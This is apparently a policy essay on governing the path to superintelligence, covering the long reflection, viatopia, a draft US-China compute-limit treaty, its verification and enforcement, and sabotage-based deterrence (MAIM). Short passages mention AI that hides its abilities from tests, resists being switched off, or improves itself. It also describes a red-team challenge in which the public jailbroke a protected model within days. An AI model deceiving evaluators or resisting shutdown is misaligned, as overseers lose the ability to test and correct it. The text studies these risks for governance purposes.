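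Stocker also doubts that the debate would reach an answer. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it, and the philosophers of a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some good things exclude each other. No state could have fully combined Athens's broad political participation with Sparta's compulsory military service under kings. If Berlin was right, people might reflect for ten thousand years and still not find one best society, though they could agree on which futures to rule out.

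*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that a static world might make people worse at thinking. People who misunderstand how things work lose out in war and commerce, and engineering rewards careful reasoning. Without economic growth, people mostly gain at each other's expense, and they use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. The post also finds a conflict in MacAskill's later account of the reflection. He wants fairly free migration, because people's choice to move somewhere is evidence that life is better there, but he also considers limits on how populous a country may become, which could close the most attractive countries to newcomers. The worry about stagnation is serious for a world that has stopped growing, but it has much less force against Ord's 2026 version, in which most technology continues to advance.

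### Steering without a destination

Other writers have tried to describe good paths without first describing where they end. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom argued that humanity should look for a *sustainable trajectory* instead of a sustainable state. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Burning just enough fuel to hover would keep the rocket up longer, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. Burning fuel faster for a while would let it escape the Earth's gravity. So a policy that looks sustainable today can be a bad one. Both sides of the argument about AI can use this comparison. Those who want speed can describe a long halt as hovering, and those who want a halt can reply that the rocket is still on the launch pad and has a fault.

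In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a more precise idea, which they call a *vector field* approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Suppose a government should give economic equality more emphasis as the world approaches superintelligence. If the recommended increase is about the same whatever the current emphasis, a socialist and a libertarian can both accept the advice "more than now", although they start and remain far apart on how much emphasis equality should get.

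The approach works only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would be just a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude patterns that nobody would want as policy. For example, two rivals might each have a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want a general rule that they attack each other more.

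One pattern they do find is that avoiding destruction by AI and avoiding catastrophic failures of coordination both deserve extra weight on many different views. They mention two very different ways to avoid coordination failures. The world could strengthen global cooperation, or it could favour paths on which a single actor gains a decisive advantage and could use it to stabilise the world if necessary. The United States and China could agree on the direction and still disagree about which of these to try.

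The engineer Eric Drexler's idea of a *Paretotopia* gives rivals a reason to prefer the cooperative way. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler argues that advanced AI could create so much wealth that everyone could gain enormously. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's resources, and that every doubling of its resources is worth the same to each of them. If AI increases the total by half, sharing equally leaves each power with 1.5 times what it had, and seizing everything would give it 3 times. Sharing is then worth

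ln 1.5 / ln 3 ≈ 37%

of what seizing everything is worth. If a failed attempt leaves a power no worse off than at the start, it should try when its chance of success is above 37%. If AI instead increases the total a thousandfold, sharing is worth

ln 1,000 / ln 2,000 ≈ 91%

as much as seizing everything, and the attempt makes sense only with at least a 91% chance of success.

The result depends on what the powers want. An actor that wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible, for example, might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. For such an actor, a chance just above 50% is enough even after thousandfold growth. Paretotopia also offers little to a government that mainly wants to dominate, because no amount of growth lets both powers be the stronger one.

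### Viatopia and the long self-correction

In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill describes viatopia as an intermediate society on track for a near-best future. He compares it to a teenager who does not know which career to choose but knows a good education will keep many open. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

MacAskill rejects utopianism because people in every generation have been confident about what a perfect society would be, and their descendants have found their errors obvious. He also rejects what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time without a larger aim. He thinks superintelligence will bring too many huge problems at once, so people will need a way to choose between them. For instance, they might have to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

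MacAskill's alternative, viatopia, borrows from John Rawls, who described "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have such goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help better arguments win over time and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it.

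MacAskill argues against piecemeal engineering using the choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, but his list doesn't settle that choice. It includes both abundance, which speeding up serves, and safety, which slowing down serves, and he doesn't say how to weigh them. He calls the list provisional and promises details in later essays.

He is more specific in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026). He compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the United States constitution, since its members locked in a process for making decisions and left later generations room to experiment. He also wants power to be widely spread. He argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance that all five would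 is about 0.03%, although the same technology might tempt all of them at once. These details make viatopia a much more definite aim, but also a more controversial one. The best joint project to build superintelligence that he can describe is led mainly by democracies, and China's government would be unlikely to accept that.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that the word "reflection" wrongly suggests people lack only time, when they have deeper flaws. In Dai's view, humans have no workable moral theory, overrate their own competence at philosophy and strategy, are easy to manipulate, and care a great deal about status and power, which some people can gain only if others lose. Dai's main source of hope is that humans have nevertheless made moral progress over a very long time, for reasons nobody fully understands. Dai concludes that humanity should preserve the conditions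 for this progress and give no one the power to end it permanently.

Ord replied that he saw this as part of the long reflection, but he would make humanity safe first. Dai expects safety to come only when the correction is mostly complete, because flawed people could send the process off course or end it early out of overconfidence.

A commenter asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected that the answer was "never". Another suggested that it may be enough to prevent the errors that nobody could correct afterwards, because people and societies learn by trial and error and will otherwise improve by themselves. Coordinating on this more modest aim requires almost no ideal and avoids any argument over which human flaws need fixing. But it relies on people recognising an uncorrectable error in time, which is one of the abilities that Dai doubts.

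### Getting better without knowing what is best

Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare options without a perfect standard. Knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. Similarly, people could agree that abolishing slavery would make the world more just without agreeing on what a perfectly just world would be like.

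Sen also warns that being closer to the ideal is not always better. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. An AI treaty could have the same problem. A halt that only the more cautious countries obey is in one sense closer to a worldwide halt than no halt is, but it could be worse than either if it let the least cautious developer take the lead.

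Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), explains when small improvements can lead people astray. Imagine five possible arrangements of society in a row, each slightly different from its neighbours, with these values:

| Arrangement | 1 | 2 (today) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 55 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 90 |

Reformers who accept only improvements will move from arrangement 2 to arrangement 1 and stop there. The best arrangement is in the other direction, and they would have to make things worse before reaching it. If values rose steadily towards the best arrangement, Sen's method would be enough. When values rise and fall along the way, people need some idea of where the best arrangements are. But Gaus adds that people know much less about distant arrangements than about nearby ones, so the value of 90 could be wrong. He is wary of asking them to give up a sure improvement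 for what only looks like the best arrangement.

Something similar could happen with AI. A government might take over its leading AI company to protect the company's secrets from spies. That could improve security, but it could also make it harder to agree later on foreign inspections or a joint project.

Gaus's problem is less serious when moves are reversible. People who move to arrangement 1 can still move toward arrangement 5 when they know more, unless the first move locks them in. So a treaty against irreversible steps might need to cover some that look like improvements, and those will be the hardest for governments to give up.

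### Feasible for whom

Critics who call the long reflection impossible usually treat feasibility as a yes-or-no matter. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that degrees are more useful. On the yes-or-no test, an outcome O is feasible if somebody can take an action A that gives it any chance at all:

P(O | A) > 0.

The long reflection passes the test of possibility, because no law of logic or nature rules it out. A wildly unlikely plan can pass too, so passing is little guide to what to do. On the test of degree, an outcome's feasibility is the probability that it comes about if the agent takes the best available action. Existing economic systems, institutions and cultures lower that probability, but reformers can sometimes change them over time.

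Feasibility also depends on whose action is in question. Lawford-Smith points out that it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let people leave North Korea, but much less so for Australia to take in North Korean migrants. Other people's unwillingness makes an outcome less feasible for an agent, but the agent's own unwillingness does not. By this standard, an American president could not call a joint halt infeasible just because the US government did not want one, but could cite China's reluctance. China's leader could likewise cite American reluctance. Both could be right, even though the two countries could halt if they acted together.

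In Lawford-Smith's account, a group counts as an agent only if it has a way to coordinate its members' actions. Humanity as a whole has no way to do this, so a critic who says that "we" could never carry out a long reflection should say which agent "we" refers to. It may be quite feasible for two governments to set up a body that could decide on a halt, and that body would have options that neither government has alone.

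Treating an ideal as a direction also affects whether it is worth pursuing. Suppose the ideal takes five steps, and each has a 60% chance of success if the previous one succeeded. The chance of completing all five is about 8%, so someone who values only the finished ideal may not try. But the attempt completes about 1.4 steps on average, and if each step is useful by itself, as a hotline or a shared safety test would be, it may well be worthwhile. The argument fails for steps that are useful only once the ideal is reached, or that are dangerous if the later steps don't follow, such as creating a powerful enforcement agency that outlives the agreement it was meant to serve.

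### Which way is forward

A direction still requires some agreement, and a simple picture shows how much. Represent possible societies as points on a flat map, and suppose each government wants to bring the world closer to its own favourite point. A small step pleases a government if it goes less than 90 degrees away from the straight line to its ideal. So half of all directions please any one government. If two governments' ideals lie at an angle θ apart, as seen from where the world is now, then

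180° − θ

out of the full 360° pleases both. When the angle is 60 degrees, a third of all directions count as progress for both. When their ideals are in opposite directions, none do. If three governments' ideals are spaced evenly around the present, no step at all pleases all three, even though every pair could find one.

Agreeing on a direction is therefore not always easier than agreeing on a destination, but it is easier when the present is bad by everyone's standards or when much better futures all lie in roughly the same direction. Drexler's thousandfold growth would have this effect. If the world is very far from everyone's ideal, people with different ideals would want nearly the same changes for much of the way and disagree later. A shared danger can also help, since governments with opposing ideals may still all want to avoid it.

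People who agree on a neutral-sounding goal like "keep options open" can still disagree about direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND called "Freedom of Action", which recommends that the United States spend money now to preserve its options on the way to superintelligence. Its stated aims include both humanity's survival and American geopolitical advantage. Some of the options the United States would preserve, such as the ability to pull far ahead, would reduce China's options.

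The easiest way to get everyone to agree on such points is to leave them vague. Almost any government could endorse material abundance, better arguments and a low risk of catastrophe without changing its plans, much as each country in the Paris climate agreement sets its own target under a shared goal. One test of whether a direction gives any guidance is whether anyone would now have to stop doing something to follow it. "Move towards viatopia" does not yet require that of anyone. Ord's rule would require developers to hold back from superintelligence until people were sure that the risk was low, had found a safer version or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. Fewer governments will sign up to it for that reason, and "unavoidable" would need a strict definition, since governments in a race tend to believe that their rivals leave them no choice.

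## How a prohibition is written, checked and ended

Drafters of a prohibition have to replace words like "unavoidable" with a test that an inspector can apply. For AI, the test can be based on an outcome, such as people losing control of a system; a capability, such as self-replication; or an input, such as the amount of computing used in training.

### Outcomes, capabilities and inputs

A ban on an outcome covers every route to it, including routes nobody foresaw, and does not go out of date as technology changes. But if a treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to destroy humanity, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, inspectors could probably confirm a violation only when it was too late to act. Under the draft, a developer that exceeds the treaty's other limits without permission is therefore legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says it is doing.

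A ban on a capability applies to a dangerous model however its developer built it. The best-known examples come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, top American and Chinese scientists want red lines against AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps to develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. The red line against deception helps enforce the others, because a model that could hide its abilities could pass any test meant to detect them.

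Developers can test a model only after they have trained it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. Tests can also miss capabilities, since users may later find ways of prompting an old model that make it perform much better.

A limit on computing is easier to apply because developers have to plan a large training run in advance, and inspectors can estimate its size from the number of chips and how long they run. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. But the amount of computing is only a proxy for danger. A limit would stop a very large medical model that threatened nobody, unless the treaty exempted it, and would miss a small model that an ingenious developer had made dangerous.

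Governments can also ban particular uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because most also have harmless uses or do not match any clear harm. In Maas's account, red lines have worked better, but drafters still have to say exactly which harm they mean. A ban on uses also does not address a system that is dangerous merely to build.

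### The red-lines campaign and its deadline

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

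The campaign endorses no particular line, which probably helped it to attract so many signatures. Its examples still need a lot of drafting. One would forbid AI systems capable of significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could argue that its directors authorised the whole research programme at the start. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's new code, so the rule would mean little unless it specified who must approve what, and how often. Another would forbid systems that people could not immediately switch off if they lost control of them. A developer can show that an off switch works on a cooperative system, but that is weak evidence that it would work on one that resisted.

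The organisers held six workshops in five countries in six months and report that the same six subjects came up independently every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence that people agree readily on what to avoid. But the participants had chosen to attend, they agreed on subjects rather than rules, and no government had to give anything up.

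The organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the February 2026 AI summit in India and define them more clearly at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July. A General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would then lead to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even under this plan, governments would only be starting to negotiate a binding treaty by the call's deadline for enforceable red lines.

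Governments look almost certain to miss the deadline. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Chesterman wrote in October that global AI governance lacked red lines, particularly for AI that nobody could control or contain. In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That framework would be due in late 2027, and it would not have to prohibit anything.

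The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is more definite because it names one thing to prohibit and requires scientific consensus and public support before the ban can end. But it leaves open how to recognise a project to build superintelligence, who would measure the consensus, and which country's public has to agree. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

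### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A clear line also gives the parties a reason to hold back together. Experiments suggest this reason is much stronger when people know where the danger begins.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put students in groups of ten and gave each student €31. Each student could spend up to €11 of this on chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Students could make non-binding pledges beforehand.

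When the students know the threshold, a group in which everyone buys 15 chips is stable, because anyone who buys one chip fewer saves €1 and loses more than €15. Most groups avoided the loss, and uncertainty about its size made little difference.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the group has bought the 100 cheap chips, each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment), so nobody gains by buying it, and cooperation collapsed.

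Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range of uncertainty in a 2014 follow-up and found a dividing line. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth buying only if

15/W + 0.05 ≥ 1,

where W is the width of the range in chips, so W must be below about 16. Groups that faced a narrow range often avoided disaster, and groups that faced a wide one almost always failed.

For AI the range is very wide. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. A developer deciding whether to train a slightly larger model is in much the same position as a student deciding whether to buy another chip, because each would give up a lot by holding back and lower the risk only a little.

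A treaty can set a definite limit well below the uncertain range. The students could have played it safe in the same way by buying all 200 chips, but none of them had a reason to keep to such a plan. A limit chosen by governments has the same weakness. A training run slightly over it would probably do no harm, so the other parties would have to impose a penalty themselves and treat even small violations as serious.

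Governments risking extinction may be more careful than students risking €15, and two or three leading countries can watch each other more easily than ten strangers can. But generous members could make up for a selfish one in the experiment, while nobody could make up for a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence. Research that narrowed the range of uncertainty would therefore help diplomats as well as engineers.

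### The draft treaty's limits

Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council governs and acts only by consensus. Its only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body coordinates inspections and adjusts the limits. Its head can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

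The treaty sorts training runs by size:

| Computing in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors on site both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below what developers were already using in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers in the middle band would have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only approved techniques. A company in France or India would need the consent of both the United States and China. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either Council member could veto an exemption.

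Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits, because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

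New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for specialised memory. China's growing chip industry makes control through these suppliers less secure.

Limits on research are the most intrusive part of the draft. They cover work on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited work, although research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. The draft cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company produced it.

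Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching that many people is manageable, but millions know the basics of AI, and a new approach might need only a few of them and some ordinary computers.

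### Inspections and violations

A country that suspects another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the inspected country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. A serious flaw is that the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

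Other provisions partly make up for this. Both powers would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned. They would promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites, and governments would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers.

An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could use sabotage or force. Since the Council needs consensus, it could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent.

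### What inspectors can detect

Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

Smaller sites matter because developers are learning to train one model across many sites at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They would therefore focus on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

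Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are doing. One method is for the operator to declare all the work its chips have done and for inspectors to check some of it by running it again. Any unexplained time has to be too short for a forbidden training run, and the draft treaty's low limit makes that time very short. If 16 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, 10,000 reach it in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of such a site's year. To rerun the work, they would also need a data centre that both governments trusted with their secrets.

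Limiting the connections between chips is simpler and looks more promising. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Inspectors could, for example, leave fast connections within a group of 128 chips and allow only slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a finished model for users, but could not be used efficiently in a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would become less reliable if training methods needed less communication between chips.

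Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for visits. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to resist a capable government were two to five years away. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

Checking what finished models are doing is harder. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously advance superintelligence much. They warned that once models could do a substantial part of AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well as their training. Since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, a treaty that relied mainly on training limits already looks too weak.

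Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, sound more confident, arguing that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. But auditing a company that cooperates is far easier than catching a government that does not, and Scher and Thiergart had governments in mind. They still conclude that states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. The obstacle is getting governments to grant that access. The Future of Life Institute finds no existing international initiative that covers compliance.

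### How better algorithms erode the limit

A fixed limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If a model takes C FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take

C / 3ᵗ

after t years. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, a hundred times the treaty's limit, would fit under the limit in a little over four years. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep lowering their thresholds. The largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it proved possible.

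Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself, and another such discovery might give inspectors little warning. This is the main argument for restricting research, and the restrictions could help even if they were imperfect. If they slowed progress so that computing needs fell to a third every two years, the four years would become more than eight.

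### Conditions for lifting the limits

If the treaty works, its members will eventually have to decide when to relax it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them specifies conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke grades possible conditions for raising a computing limit on whether they are accurate, meaning that they track the real danger, and verifiable, meaning that there is no doubt about whether the parties have met them. Finke also considers how much freedom each condition leaves to individual countries and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

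| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated, so all must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
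| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to follow later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

If a treaty's limits end on a fixed date, everyone can tell when it has arrived, but the date has no connection with the danger, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. If the limits end after a period without incidents, that period provides little evidence about the more powerful models that the treaty has kept anyone from building. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also cause an incident on purpose. If the limits end only once a global project includes a particular country, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

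Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to measure. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Parties to a treaty who took the first result as proof of safety would have raised its limit too soon.

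Scher and colleagues suggest that relaxing the limits should require several conditions to be met together, including a years-long record of solving safety problems and an established consensus that the methods work. Finke would set the limits for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them, which the parties would then have to accept. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

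The two proposals also set different rules for withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's rule makes joining less risky, but it also makes it easy for a member that wants to race to leave.

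### Whether the old disagreement returns

Countries that joined for different reasons will want different evidence before they relax the limits. Finke adds that governments may be more or less cautious than their expert advisers. A panel could answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular safety method works, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Even governments that agree on every fact could disagree for years about when to end a prohibition. Suppose the risk from building superintelligence starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current value. A government willing to accept a 5% risk would be ready to end the prohibition after about 13 years, while one that insisted on 1% would wait about 28.

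If the governments disagree about ending the prohibition, the treaty's default decides which one gets its way. Finke's treaty ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so the less cautious government can end it by refusing to agree. The treaty by Scher and colleagues continues until the Council agrees to change it, so the more cautious of the two powers can keep the limits in place for as long as both remain members. The second default is safer if the main danger is building superintelligence too early, but it could turn a temporary halt into a permanent one.

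Progress in safety research could make the disagreement worse. As long as everyone believes that superintelligence would kill its makers, nobody gains by racing. As safety methods improve, a safe victory becomes more likely, and the parties again have reason to disagree about who should win. In the earlier example of three blocs, each would want to race once it had more than a 60% chance of winning safely. Few people would call a technology safe if it had a 40% chance of ending in defeat or catastrophe. The parties could therefore be strongly tempted to break the treaty well before they had met its conditions.

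The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on some rules at the start, for example that only a joint project may ever build superintelligence, or that nobody may raise the limit for one country alone. Such rules should be easier to accept while nobody knows who will be ahead when the treaty ends. Finke's plan of deciding later makes sense for technical conditions, because researchers will know more in five years, but less so for who may build, because by then governments will also know more about which of them stands to gain.

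The first few increases may not raise these questions. Finke envisages a series of gradual increases, and the early ones might allow better medical or scientific tools without bringing superintelligence within reach. Governments with very different ideals could approve the early increases on technical evidence. Before approving the increase that would let someone build superintelligence, they would also have to agree on who would control it and what it would be for.

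## Who stops a violator, and who restrains the enforcer

If a country breaks a prohibition and ignores the complaints, someone has to stop it. But an organisation that can stop any AI project could also use that power to favour some countries' projects, or to decide what kind of future everyone gets. A preventive agreement therefore needs enforcement that can stop a superpower without letting anyone use it to rule other countries.

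### From exposure to force

The mildest penalty is publicity. Inspectors or whistleblowers release evidence of a breach, and other governments stop trusting the violator. Finke assumes that nobody can switch off a great power's AI programme from outside, so the great power's main reason to comply is its reputation. Reputation matters most to a government that expects to keep trading with the others. Finke considers it uncertain whether countries with advanced AI would still gain from trading with those that lack it, so exposure may deter a country least when it is close to superintelligence.

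Members can also withhold benefits. Scher and colleagues would offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Losing these would hurt a country that cannot replace them but would matter little to the United States or China.

Denying a violator chips works as long as few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a licensing system that records each advanced chip, its buyer and any later transfer, with on-site inspections to confirm the chips' locations. The system is aimed mainly at terrorists and small rogue states. A large country that breaks a treaty would still have its existing chips. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they want people to keep using today's AI. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would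 give the others plenty of time to respond.

Economic sanctions require most large economies to take part and bear some of the cost. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat severe sanctions as a baseline and find few concrete proposals for anything else that would make a major power comply. As a rough illustration of how severe the sanctions would have to be, suppose a breach gives a country a 10% chance of a prize worth 1,000, and other countries have a 50% chance of detecting and punishing the breach. The expected gain is 100, so the penalty must exceed 200 to deter the country. If winning the prize would also put the country beyond the reach of sanctions, the penalty must exceed about 222.

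Sabotage and military force can stop a project even if the government behind it refuses to change course. The attacker has to find the project, damage it faster than the owner can repair it, and avoid starting a larger war. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

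Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their strategy on sabotage. They argue that a government watching a rival approach superintelligence would fear for its survival, because the rival might control the system and dominate everyone, or lose control of it and destroy everyone. The government would therefore rather disable the project than wait. Each power expects the others to reason this way, so it expects its own bid for dominance to fail and does not make one. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

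MAIM is partly a forecast. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their security and therefore use force to keep rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to make the standoff safer. They propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. They also propose that governments build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and accept inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as more realistic than a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want many of the abilities a moratorium would forbid.

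The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why that logic does not carry over to a race for AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits survives. Striking first is worthwhile only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, V is the value of victory, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100, I is 1 and π is 50%, victory has to be worth more than 102. If π is only 10%, it has to be worth more than 910. More destructive weapons thus make a first strike less attractive.

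In a race to AGI, waiting does not guarantee survival, because a rival's uncontrolled system would ruin both countries. Let π now be the chance that a project succeeds, and suppose the rival would run the same risk if the first country held back. The expected loss from catastrophe is then the same either way, so D cancels out, and racing is worthwhile whenever

V > I/π.

If a project has a 50% chance of success, a government has reason to attempt it when the prize is worth more than twice the cost, however terrible the catastrophe. Sabotage can restore deterrence by lowering the chance of success. But even if sabotage cuts that chance to 5%, a prize worth more than 20 times the cost still justifies the attempt, and a government that hopes to dominate the world would probably value the prize far more highly than that. On these assumptions, sabotage must be almost certain to work to deter such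 a government.

### What MAIM assumes

Governments have to see a dangerous project in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are fairly visible but better algorithms are not. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had followed Chinese AI for years.

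False alarms could start a war. Suppose one in fifty suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm over 90% of real bids and 10% of harmless projects. Only about 16% of their alarms would be about real bids, but a government that feared subjugation might attack anyway. Spying can also make the race worse, since an agent who learns how far a rival has progressed may also steal its methods.

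Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let governments demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it cannot yet see whether the rival has crossed it. The government could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work.

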